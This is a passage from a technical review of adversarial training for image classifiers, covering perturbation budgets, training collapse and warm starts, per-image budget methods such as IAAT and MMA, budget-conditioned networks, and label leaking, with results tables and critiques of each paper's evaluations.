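Shaeiri and colleagues had the same problem when they trained an MNIST network at 0.5. It scored 80% under the attack used in training, although the true figure can't be above 11.35%. A PGD attack with 1,000 smaller steps lowered the score to 30%, and one that followed the exact gradient instead of only its signs lowered it to between 14% and 20%. When they trained with a finer attack, the final training loss was 1.2 instead of 0.6. They believe training at 0.5 would fail completely if the attack used in training were accurate enough.

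Other data can have a lower limit. If two images of different classes differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, an attacker can turn both into the image halfway between them, and no classifier can label both correctly. Shaeiri and colleagues worked out that, for two classes with normally distributed features and an L2 attacker, even the best possible classifier can only guess once the budget reaches half the distance between the class averages.

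### Getting stuck near the starting weights

The collapse at 0.4 happens below the grey-image limit, and Shaeiri and colleagues showed that a robust network exists at that budget. From random starting weights, they couldn't get the training loss to fall at budgets above about 0.35. At 0.4, training failed with both optimisation algorithms they tried, several learning rates, batches of 16 to 10,000 images, different PGD settings, and a much larger 18-layer residual network. The apparent success of training with FGSM came from gradient masking, in which the network's gradients stop being useful for finding attacks.

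Training at 0.4 succeeded with a "warm start" from the weights of a network trained at 0.3. Five more epochs at 0.4 produced the network that kept 90% accuracy at that budget. Accuracy at 0.3 also rose, from 91% to 94%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Starting from an ordinarily trained network didn't help.

Raising the budget from zero by 0.01 per epoch worked slightly better, with 91% accuracy at 0.4. A developer can also watch the training loss and stop when it suddenly jumps, without knowing the largest workable budget beforehand.

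The linear classifier helps explain why the starting point matters. The logistic loss is about ln 2 − m/2 when the margin m is small, and an attacker lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁. Moving the weights slightly away from zero therefore lowers the worst-case loss only if the average margin before the attack exceeds ε‖w‖₁. If no choice of weights achieves this, zero weights are optimal, and the classifier gives every input the same answer. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that linear classifiers with more than two classes also end up at zero weights once the budget is large enough.

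A linear classifier has no better solution to find in this case, because its loss is convex and any minimum that training reaches is the lowest. A deep network's loss isn't convex, so a good solution can exist beyond a region of higher loss. Shaeiri and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. With random starting weights, the curve became non-convex as the budget grew, but with the warm start it was close to convex, and the loss at the original budget of 0.3 stayed low along the whole line. Training seems to have moved among networks that were already robust at 0.3 until it reached one that was robust at 0.4.

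Deep networks usually start with small weights, which puts them near the point where a linear classifier gets stuck. Liu and colleagues tracked the first 2,000 weight updates of CIFAR-10 networks and found that with larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved less, and the error fell more slowly.

Training can also become unstable. A tiny change in the weights can move the worst-case image from one side of the allowed region to the other, a distance of up to 2ε, so the gradient used to update the weights can jump. Liu and colleagues proved this bound on the difference between the gradients at two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

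‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

A and B are constants that describe how quickly the gradient changes with the weights and with the image. In ordinary training, ε is zero, so the difference between the gradients at two sets of weights vanishes as the weights approach each other. In adversarial training, a difference of up to 2εB can remain. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, gradients at the end of training were larger for larger budgets, which suggests that the weights were still oscillating.

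Training at 0.4 can succeed even from random starting weights. Liu and colleagues trained a small MNIST network at a constant 0.4, and it reached 91.4% accuracy under the PGD attack used in training. Gradually raising the budget during training improved this to 93.3% and made training succeed over a wider range of learning rates. The learning rate may therefore explain some of the earlier failures. Shaeiri and colleagues tried no rate below 0.001 with Adam, the optimisation algorithm that Liu and colleagues used.

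All these scores at 0.4 are probably too high. Square Attack lowered the score of Liu and colleagues' constant-budget network to 80.4% and that of their gradual one to 83.0%. Shaeiri and colleagues tested their warm-started network with many attacks, including 100 million random changes per image, but not with Square Attack.

### Networks that are too small

Mądry and colleagues found that small networks can fail to learn even at a budget of 0.3. They began with an MNIST network with 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units after that, and repeatedly doubled its size. Under PGD training, the small networks gave every image the same label, although they were accurate after ordinary training. Larger networks learned to resist the attack, and the loss under attack kept falling as they grew.

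Mądry and colleagues argue that learning fails because a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary than an ordinary one. It has to separate the whole region around each image, not just the images themselves, and a small network may be unable to represent such a boundary.

But some small networks fail because training can't find the right weights. Liu and colleagues point out that developers can make small robust networks by training large ones and then removing many of the weights, so a small network can sometimes represent a robust classifier that it wouldn't learn if trained from scratch. They trace part of the problem to "dead" units, which output zero for every image. Adversarial training favours these units because an attacker can't change their output. If every unit in a layer dies, the later layers receive no information about the image and the earlier ones receive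 no gradient, so the network can't recover. This usually happens in narrow networks trained at large budgets.

Network size doesn't explain why Sharma and Chen's training failed at a budget of 0.4, since a much larger network also failed at that budget and training with the warm start succeeded on a network of the same size.

### What a larger budget costs on photographs

On CIFAR-10, Shaeiri and colleagues took their network trained at 8/255, trained it for five more epochs at a larger budget, and again tested it with 200-step PGD.

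| Training budget | No attack | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Attack at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Raising the training budget to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 12 points and raises accuracy against attacks at 16/255 by 14 points. If every attack used that full budget, the change would raise overall accuracy once attackers altered a little under half of the inputs. Training at 32/255 is hard to justify, because the network correctly classifies only a third of unaltered images and is only 6 points better than guessing against attacks at 32/255.

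The gradual method that worked on MNIST failed here. Shaeiri and colleagues tried several schedules, but the resulting networks either had poor accuracy under attack or overfitted.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues later compared several training methods at 16/255 on an 18-layer residual network, in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) and its supplementary material. They tested the trained networks with GAMA, a stronger relative of PGD, along with AutoAttack and Square Attack.

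| Method | Training budget | No attack | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| Standard PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% | 27.82% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% | 18.87% |
| Warm start with PGD | 16/255 | 72.04% | 48.80% | 23.01% | 30.21% |

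Standard PGD training doesn't collapse at 16/255, even from random weights, but it loses 16 points of clean accuracy. The warm start recovers 7 of those points but lowers accuracy under the GAMA attack by nearly 4 points. TRADES does worse against 16/255 attacks when trained at 16/255 than when trained at 8/255.

### Changes that alter the true class

At 16/255, some of the lost accuracy may come from training the network on wrong labels. Standard adversarial training requires the original label for every allowed change, which makes sense only if the change doesn't alter the image's class. Addepalli and colleagues use "oracle label" to mean the label a person would give an image. They call a change oracle-invariant if it preserves that label and oracle-sensitive if it alters it.

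On CIFAR-10, researchers treat changes of 8/255 as too small to alter what a person sees, although Bartoldson and colleagues found exceptions when they tested people. At 32/255, attacks often turn an image into something a person would label differently. Both kinds of change occur at 16/255. An attack built on an ordinarily trained network looks like noise and leaves the object recognisable, while one built on a robust network tends to add features of another class, because such networks rely on features that people also recognise.

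This gives the network conflicting training examples. In one of the paper's examples, the attack changes a picture of a frog until it looks partly like a deer. The network is then trained to answer "frog", even though similar pictures in the training set are labelled "deer". Learning to ignore the deer-like features makes the network worse at recognising real deer.

The perturbation size at which the apparent class changes also varies between images. In the examples Addepalli and colleagues inspected, attacks at 16/255 and 24/255 changed the apparent class of low-contrast images but not of high-contrast ones. This supports setting a separate budget for each image, but their method keeps one budget for all images and changes the output the network is trained to produce.

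### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

The method, called Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, builds on TRADES, which penalises predictions that change under attack. It also uses adversarial weight perturbation, which briefly shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction before each update so that training favours solutions that tolerate small shifts. For a maximum budget of 16/255 and 110 epochs, training goes as follows:

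1. For the first quarter of training, the attack budget stays at 4/255. It then rises steadily and reaches 16/255 in the last epoch.
2. Until the budget reaches 12/255, about three quarters of the way through, every attacked image has the network's prediction on the clean image as its target.
3. Above 12/255, the program alternates between two kinds of training step. In one, it attacks the image at 24/255, which is large enough to bring out features of another class, and then clamps the change to the current budget. The target is a mixture of the network's predictions on the clean image and on the image attacked at 24/255. The weight on the clean prediction falls from 1 to 0.8 by the end.
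4. In the other kind of step, the attack looks for a change that fools the network while keeping the image's appearance. It maximises the usual loss minus a penalty called LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing a network's internal responses to them. The target is again the prediction on the clean image.

Suppose the network gives a clean frog picture a 90% probability of "frog" and 5% of "deer". For the version attacked at 24/255, it gives 20% to "frog" and 70% to "deer". If the clean prediction has a weight of 0.8 and the attacked prediction 0.2, the target for the clamped image is 76% "frog" and 18% "deer". This target still favours "frog" but allows the network to respond to the deer-like features.

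The network's own prediction at 24/255 is used in place of a human label, on the grounds that attacks on robust networks tend to look like the class they imitate. The LPIPS penalty is also computed with the network being trained, using a running average of its weights, because distances from a standard image network didn't separate the two kinds of change. If the network has learned the wrong features for deer, the targets will be wrong too.

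The resulting 18-layer network had 80.24% clean accuracy. It scored 50.88% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 22.73% under GAMA and 31.16% under Square Attack at 16/255. It was 8 points more accurate than the warm start on clean images and about equally accurate at 16/255. Standard PGD training at 16/255 was 4 points better under GAMA but 15 points worse on clean images, so it would give higher overall accuracy only if attackers altered at least about 79% of the inputs, all at the full budget.

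At a budget of 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues give most weight to two similar attacks that don't use gradients, Square Attack and RayS, because the images these attacks produce keep their original class. That fits the paper's goal, since a network shouldn't have to call an image a frog once it looks like a deer. But these attacks are also weaker, and a stronger attack that preserves the class might lower the scores.

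The method also did well with a wider network. Compared with TRADES plus adversarial weight perturbation, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.17% to 58.04% at 8/255 and from 23.11% to 26.57% at 16/255, while clean accuracy stayed at about 85.3%. Further tests on the 18-layer network show where the improvement comes from:

| Version | No attack | GAMA at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square Attack at 16/255 |
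|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 16/255, no oracle steps | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |
| Rising budget, no oracle steps | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Full method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

The rising budget accounts for 5.5 of the 8.6 points gained in clean accuracy and most of the gain at 8/255. Gradual budgets can therefore work on CIFAR-10, although Shaeiri and colleagues failed with them. The mixed targets and the LPIPS penalty add another 3 points of clean accuracy but lower accuracy at 16/255 under both attacks. Some loss under GAMA is expected because GAMA can change an image's true class, but the smaller loss under Square Attack is harder to explain that way.

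An experiment on image contrast gives better support for the oracle idea. Addepalli and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 test images into ten groups by contrast and attacked them at 24/255. Their method's advantage over TRADES with weight perturbation grew with contrast, so it was largest on the images most likely to keep their class under attack.

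## Budgets that vary by example, and one network for many budgets

Addepalli and colleagues' results suggest that the right budget differs from image to image, and several methods set a separate budget for each training image. Another approach trains a single network on many budgets and gives it the current budget as an extra input, so an operator can adjust the trained network without retraining. Both approaches do well against PGD, but the evidence that they work against AutoAttack is weaker.

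### A separate radius for each image

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) argues that a fixed budget makes the network's task impossible on some images. In one CIFAR-10 example, a change of 8/255 can make a bird look like a deer. Other images keep their class under much larger changes, so their budget could be larger than 8/255.

Their method, Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training (IAAT), stores a budget for each training image, called its radius, and updates it once per epoch. Suppose an image's radius is 8/255. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the program adjusts it in steps of 1.9/255:

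1. It attacks the image with PGD at 9.9/255. If the network still gives the correct label, the proposed radius is 9.9/255.
2. If that attack succeeds, the program tries again at 8/255. If the network resists, the proposed radius stays at 8/255.
3. If both attacks succeed, the proposed radius is 6.1/255.
4. The stored radius moves a tenth of the way towards the proposed one, so it becomes 8.19/255, 8/255 or 7.81/255.
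5. The program attacks the image at the new radius and trains the network on the result. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, the program trains on that instead.

A radius therefore changes by at most 0.19/255 per epoch, and each image needs up to three attacks per epoch instead of one.

An untrained network guesses, so nearly every attack on it succeeds and the radii would shrink quickly. To prevent this, the program uses 8/255 for every image during the first 5 or 10 epochs. The average radius later settles at about 11/255, with some images well above 8/255 and others below it. Balaji and colleagues found that images with small radii tended to look ambiguous to people.

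They compared IAAT with standard adversarial training at 8/255. The attack was PGD at 8/255 with 1,000 steps.

| Dataset and network | No attack, fixed budget | No attack, IAAT | Under attack, fixed budget | Under attack, IAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
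| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, IAAT gains 4.1 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.2 points of accuracy under attack. In Hou and Liu's experiments, lowering a fixed budget from 8/255 to 4/255 gained a similar 4.4 points of clean accuracy but lost 6.5 points under attack. Balaji and colleagues compared the two approaches directly by training networks at each budget from 1/255 to 8/255 in steps of 1/255, and IAAT did better than the trade-off curve those networks formed.

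The initial period at 8/255 accounts for some of the robustness. Without it, the ResNet-18 had 89.62% clean accuracy and 38.08% under attack. A developer using IAAT therefore still has to choose a starting budget, which affects the result.

The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because the only adversarially trained baseline used a budget of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget. With a 50-layer residual network, IAAT raised clean accuracy from 50.99% to 62.71%. Its accuracy was higher than the baseline's against attacks at 4/255 (61.52% versus 50.89%) but lower at 16/255 (22.72% versus 35.82%). A network trained at a smaller fixed budget would probably also gain against weak attacks and lose against strong ones, so these results don't show that setting a separate radius for each image caused the differences.

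### Pushing the decision boundary away

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used per-image budgets for a different purpose. Its method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, tries to increase the margin d(x), which is the size of the smallest change that fools the network. It does this for each correctly classified image until d(x) reaches a cap, d_max.

The program first runs PGD on the image, starting with the budget stored from the previous epoch. It then searches along the line from the original image through the attacked one for the point where the network's answer changes. The distance from the original image to that point is its estimate of d(x), and it trains the network on that point. Because the point lies on the decision boundary, a small weight update that lowers the loss there puts the point on the correct side and moves the boundary farther from the original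 image.

Training with a fixed budget doesn't always have this effect. Define the loss as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, which is zero at the boundary and positive where the network is wrong. Suppose d(x) is 4/255, the training budget is 8/255, and the worst-case loss at 8/255 is 2. A weight update might lower that loss to 1.5. The network is still wrong at 8/255, and the update doesn't control where between 0 and 8/255 the first error occurs. The boundary could even move closer, to 3/255.

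Ding and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the training budget equals d(x), a successful update increases d(x) or leaves it unchanged. If the budget is smaller, the update raises a lower bound on d(x), and if it is larger, the update raises only an upper bound. This helps explain why fixed budgets fail on difficult images. They also tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images under an L2 version of each method. At the end of training, d(x) was below 0.05 for 37.8% of the images with a fixed budget and for 20.4% with MMA. The fixed budget was 2.5, five times the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, so the difference may be smaller at ordinary budgets.

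They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with L∞ budgets and tested them with many PGD runs, including attacks transferred from the other networks in the study. Budgets are in units of 1/255.

| Training | No attack | Attack at 4 | Attack at 8 | Attack at 12 | Attack at 16 | Attack at 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| PGD at 16 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
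| PGD at 24 | 10.90% | 10.60% | 10.34% | 10.11% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| PGD, growing to 24 | 58.36% | 49.05% | 41.13% | 32.10% | 23.76% | 9.66% |
| MMA, cap of 32 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

Compared with PGD training at 8/255, MMA is 0.8 points less accurate on clean images and 2.9 points less accurate against attacks at 4/255, but 6.6 points more accurate at 16/255. Its main advantage is that a badly chosen setting does little harm. Raising the MMA cap from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy from 88.59% to 84.36%, whereas raising a fixed budget from 8/255 to 24/255 made training fail. Few images can reach a d(x) of 32/255, but MMA perturbs each image only as far as its current decision boundary, so a cap set too high doesn't force the network to train on perturbations it can't learn to resist.

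The TRADES network weakens the case for per-image budgets. It was trained with one budget for all images and has about the same clean accuracy as MMA, but it is 5.7 points more accurate against attacks at 8/255 and slightly more accurate at 12/255. Ding and colleagues point out that TRADES changes the loss while MMA changes the budget, so a developer could combine them.

### Budgets that grow during training

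The theorem also suggests a simpler remedy. Early in training, almost every d(x) is close to zero, so a large fixed budget exceeds all of them. A budget that starts at zero and rises slowly is more likely to stay below d(x) as the network becomes more robust. Ding and colleagues raised the budget steadily over the first 50 epochs and then held it constant. At 24/255, this raised clean accuracy from chance level to 58.36%. At 16/255, where ordinary PGD training already worked, it raised clean accuracy from 68.86% to 70.68% and accuracy against attacks at 8/255 from 46.09% to 47.00%.

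This agrees with the gains that Addepalli and colleagues got from a rising budget, but not with the failures that Shaeiri and colleagues had on CIFAR-10. The developer still has to choose the final budget. The network that ended at 24/255 was 12 points less accurate on clean examples than the one that ended at 16/255, but 2 points more accurate against attacks at 16/255.

The budget can also grow within a single attack. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) measures changes by how much brightness moves between pixels and how far, rather than by the L∞ norm. In its CIFAR-10 training, each attack began with a budget of 0.01 and multiplied it by 1.5 every five steps. The attack stopped as soon as it fooled the network, or after 50 steps, when the budget had reached 0.38. Images that were harder to fool therefore received larger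 changes, without the need to store a radius between epochs.

Wong and colleagues introduced this schedule to avoid a "robustness cliff" like the one in the 2017 MNIST network. Their CIFAR-10 network was 76% accurate at a budget of 0.1, while an ordinarily trained one was 3% accurate. This shows that adversarial training works against this attack. It doesn't show that the growing budget removes the cliff, because they didn't train a network with a fixed budget for comparison.

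### Blind Adversarial Training

IAAT and MMA give robust images larger budgets. In *Blind Adversarial Training*, Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020) were more worried about budgets growing too large. Their method starts with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest L2 change that moves an image just past the decision boundary. The boundary shifts during training, and DeepFool sometimes returns an unreasonably large change, which the method corrects in two steps called cutoff and scale.

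Suppose DeepFool finds changes of length 2, 4 and 9 for three images. Their mean length is 5, and the cutoff shortens any longer change to that length, which gives 2, 4 and 5. Scaling by 0.9 then gives 1.8, 3.6 and 4.5. Changes that ended just past the boundary now end just before it, which stops altered images of different classes from overlapping. The network trains on the altered and unaltered images with equal weight. The method is called "blind" because the developer never sets a budget, although the developer does choose the factor of 0.9.

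This produces networks that are accurate on clean images and resist small attacks, but often not large ones. On MNIST, Xie and colleagues compared it with PGD training at 0.3, testing both with 20-step PGD:

| Training on MNIST | No attack | Attack at 0.1 | Attack at 0.2 | Attack at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 0.3 | 98.7% | 98.0% | 96.6% | 93.8% |
| Blind | 98.5% | 95.6% | 72.6% | 5.8% |

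The blind method trains on L2 changes without using the attacker's L∞ budget of 0.3, so Xie and colleagues reasonably call the comparison slightly unfair to it. But 0.3 is the standard test budget on MNIST, and a developer who used this method to avoid choosing a budget would have a network with almost no protection at 0.3. The blind method also did worse on clothing images, where its accuracy at 0.1 was 42.3%, compared with 74.6% for PGD training at 0.1.

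The attack in the CIFAR-10 experiment was probably too weak to separate robust networks from fragile ones. At a budget of 0.03, or about 7.7/255, the blind network scored 46.8% and the PGD-trained one 46.6%, but an ordinarily trained network still scored 39.5%. The ordinary network that Amini and colleagues tested scored only 4.86% at the much smaller budget of 2/255.

### Per-image budgets under AutoAttack

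Balaji et al., Ding et al., and Xie et al. published their methods before AutoAttack was in general use. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Yu, Zhou et al., 2022) later used AutoAttack to test budgets that vary by example. Its method raises each image's budget from zero in increments of 2/255, with three PGD steps after each increase, until the loss on the image reaches a target or the budget reaches a maximum. Images that are easy to attack therefore get small budgets.

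Yu and colleagues tested smaller budgets for easy images separately from larger budgets for hard ones. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, stopped training early, and attacked it with a budget of 8/255.

| Training budgets | No attack | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 for every image | 82.02% | 52.59% | 48.23% |
| Smaller for easily attacked images | 82.97% | 52.87% | 45.54% |
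| Larger for hard-to-attack images, up to 14/255 | 76.37% | 56.31% | 48.86% |

Smaller budgets for easily attacked images do not seem to lower accuracy under PGD, but they lower it by 2.7 points under AutoAttack. The same thing happened when Yu and colleagues added adversarial weight perturbation. PGD accuracy rose from 55.54% to 56.97%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 49.96% to 48.38%. IAAT also gives easily attacked images smaller budgets, but Balaji and colleagues tested it only with PGD and transfer attacks, so its true loss of robustness could be larger than the 1.2 points they measured.

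Using larger budgets for hard images raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points, which is a poor trade for most uses. The larger budgets helped more without early stopping. After 200 epochs, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.17% with them and 42.88% with the fixed budget, so they prevented much of the robust overfitting. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a larger fixed budget also helped late in training, so this benefit may not require varying the budget by image.

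Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, report that MMA failed to beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. They propose a cheaper rule that needs no search. Let m be the probability the network gives the correct class on the unaltered image, minus its highest probability for any wrong class. The image's budget is then

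ε = 8/255 · exp(αm)

With α = 0.5, an image with m = 0.8 gets a budget of about 11.9/255, and one with m = −0.8 gets about 5.4/255. Fakorede and colleagues report that the rule improves the robustness of both standard adversarial training and TRADES.

In *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, Yang and Xu use a second classifier, trained only on clean images, to determine whether an attack has gone too far. IAAT uses the network being trained, but that network's boundary has already adapted to attacked images. After each attack, Yang and Xu's method computes s, the second classifier's highest class probability minus its probability for the correct class. It then multiplies the image's radius by ρ/s and caps the result at a preset maximum. If ρ is 0.2 and s is 0.4, the radius halves.

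The developer has to choose ρ, much as they would choose a budget. In Yang and Xu's tests, raising ρ generally made the network more robust to FGSM and less accurate on clean images. Per-image methods replace the training budget with another setting that controls the same trade-off. Among these settings, MMA's cap has the clearest advantage because the results depend little on it.

### A network that takes the budget as an input

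Hou and Liu's five networks trained at fixed budgets each did best in a different situation. Keeping all five means storing 55.87 million weights and deciding which network to use. An ensemble of all five scored only 20.13% under PGD at 8/255. Hou and Liu reason that the five networks learn similar representations of images and differ only in adjustments that depend on the budget. They therefore propose the Threat Conditional Network, a single network that takes both the image and the budget ε as input.

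To make those adjustments, the network first turns ε into a longer list of numbers:

Φ(ε) = [sin(2πωε), cos(2πωε)]

Here ω is a list of random frequencies, and Φ(ε) contains one sine and one cosine for each. Nearby budgets produce similar values of Φ(ε), but the range of frequencies lets later layers respond to ε in complicated ways. Hou and Liu also tried giving the network ε itself, or a separately learned list of numbers for each budget, and found that the sines and cosines worked best overall.

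A small additional network converts Φ(ε) into two numbers, Γ and B, for each channel of the main network. A channel is the output of one filter across the whole image. If F is a channel's output, the Threat Conditional Network replaces it with

(1 + Γ(ε)) · F + B(ε)

Everything else is shared across budgets. These additions increase the number of weights in a ResNet-18 by 4.6%, from 11.17 to 11.69 million, and the computation per image by about 0.1%. Raising the stated budget from 0 to 8/255 lowers the scale factor in all 16 adjusted layers, by less than 0.04 in each. Hou and Liu suggest that this damps unstable responses when attacks are stronger. Their figures are for whole layers, so individual channels may change more.

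During training, the program draws a budget at random, attacks the image at that budget, and gives the network that budget as an input. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet-18, the probability of no attack was 3/7, and budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 each had probability 1/7. For comparison, Hou and Liu trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on random budgets without giving it the budget. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD, with budgets in units of 1/255. The Threat Conditional Network receives the correct budget in every column.

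| Network | No attack | Attack at 1 | Attack at 2 | Attack at 4 | Attack at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random budgets | 87.59% | 83.78% | 78.58% | 67.01% | 39.21% |
| Threat Conditional, all five budgets equally likely | 92.08% | 86.44% | 80.44% | 66.69% | 43.45% |
| Threat Conditional, more clean images | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from telling the network the budget. In the middle row, where all five budgets were equally likely in training, the Threat Conditional Network beats the ordinary one by 4.5 points on clean images and 4.2 points at 8/255. The network in the last row trained on more clean images than a uniform choice would give, which alone could have raised its clean accuracy.

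At 8/255, the Threat Conditional Network also scores 2.1 points higher than Hou and Liu's network trained only at that budget, but the fixed-budget network is a weak baseline.

### Where the conditional network falls behind

Results on Tiny-ImageNet were much worse. With WideResNet, the Threat Conditional Network scored 21.82% at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for the network trained at that budget. At 4/255 it scored 42.02%, compared with 47.58%. It came within about 1.5 points of the matched networks only with small budgets or no attack.

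With ResNet-18 on the same dataset, it trailed the matched network in all five columns, and its scores were close to those of a single ordinary network trained at 4/255. The ordinary network had 55.44% clean accuracy and 33.46% accuracy at 8/255, while the Threat Conditional Network had 54.99% and 34.01%. Telling the network the budget seems to have helped little here, and Hou and Liu don't explain why. The method did much better on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. That is evidence against the explanation that scaling and shifting channels is too limited an adjustment when there are many classes.

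Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Hou and Liu's network scored 25.28% with ResNet-18, compared with 31.29% for the network trained at 8/255, and 24.47% with WideResNet, compared with 37.51%. In both cases it was also less accurate than the network trained at 4/255. It came out ahead only at 1/255, by less than a point. These results, from the paper's own tables, contradict its claim that the network matches or beats the best fixed-budget network at every attack budget and under every attack tried.

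With ResNet-18, switching the attack from PGD to AutoAttack at 8/255 lowered the Threat Conditional Network's accuracy by 20 points and the matched network's by 12. The Threat Conditional Network's lead under PGD is therefore poor evidence that it is more robust.

### When the stated budget is wrong

An attacker doesn't announce a budget, so the scores for a correctly informed network describe a situation that an operator will rarely face. Hou and Liu tested what happens when the stated budget is wrong, using the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 20-step PGD:

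| Stated budget | No attack | Attack at 1 | Attack at 2 | Attack at 4 | Attack at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.85% | 86.60% | 74.50% | 44.93% | 11.68% |
| 1 | 92.86% | 87.46% | 79.48% | 58.06% | 22.16% |
| 8 | 87.44% | 83.73% | 79.58% | 69.80% | 45.16% |

Stating a budget of 0 during an attack at 8/255 lowers accuracy from 45.16% to 11.68%, while stating 8/255 when there is no attack lowers it from 93.85% to 87.44%. Underestimating the attacker's budget lowers accuracy more than overestimating it by the same amount, as was also true when developers chose a training budget.

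Overstating the budget can improve accuracy. Against an attack at 4/255, the network is 3.4 points more accurate when the operator states 8/255 than when the operator states the true budget. Hou and Liu also tested attacks at 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, stating 8/255 each time. The network scored 64.04%, 57.63% and 51.35%, compared with 60.05%, 54.47% and 48.70% for the ordinary network trained at 8/255. They present this as evidence that their network handles budgets it hasn't seen. Although the attacks were new, the network had trained on the stated budget, so the experiment doesn't test how it performs when given a new value of ε.

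An operator who knows nothing about the attacker can therefore always state a budget of 8/255. Under PGD, this gives an average accuracy of 73.14% over the five columns, compared with 74.66% when the stated budget is always correct and 71.23% for the ordinary network trained on random budgets. Stating the wrong budget lowers accuracy no more than training with the wrong budget does.

But always stating 8/255 gives up the 93.85% clean accuracy that made the method attractive. The network is also only 25.28% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, where the stated budget is correct. An ordinary network trained at 8/255 is 6 points more accurate in that test and only 3.4 points less accurate on clean images. Hou and Liu didn't run AutoAttack with a wrongly stated budget, so the advantage of overstating the budget when the attacker uses 4/255 might disappear under that stronger attack.

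The method would be more realistic as a manual control. An operator could set the stated budget to 0 in normal conditions and switch to 8/255 on learning of an attack, without training or loading another network. Judging by the PGD scores, if every attack used the full 8/255, switching would increase overall accuracy once attackers altered more than about 16% of inputs. The operator would have to learn of the attack from something other than the network's answers, and until then the network would have little protection.

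Hou and Liu leave automatic estimation of the budget to future work. An attacker who knows how the estimator works could look for a large change that it estimates as small or zero, so a fair test would have to attack the estimator and the classifier together.

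## Networks trained on one attack algorithm and tested with another

An attacker can keep the training budget and norm but use a better algorithm to search the same set of allowed changes. Although the min-max objective covers every change in that set, the network trains only on the changes its own attack finds. A network trained with FGSM can have 87% accuracy against FGSM and 0% against PGD at the same budget. A network trained with ten PGD steps usually loses about 5 percentage points of accuracy when the attacker switches from PGD to AutoAttack.

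### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet with one-step attacks. They compared FGSM with an attack that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. In each row of the table, training and testing used the same attack. Budgets are in units of 1/255.

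| Attack | No attack | Attack at 2 | Attack at 4 | Attack at 8 | Attack at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step to the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained network was about 10 points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. A single step produces a simple, predictable pattern, and the network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the correct label or took many steps.

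The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with FGSM also leaked labels, but only 79 out of 10,000 at a budget of 0.3. The attack caused far more errors than leaks, so nobody had noticed the leaks.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack doesn't use the correct label. Its explanation is that after one-step training, a step along the gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it, making the image easier to classify. This second explanation is compatible with the first, but doesn't require the network to decode anything.

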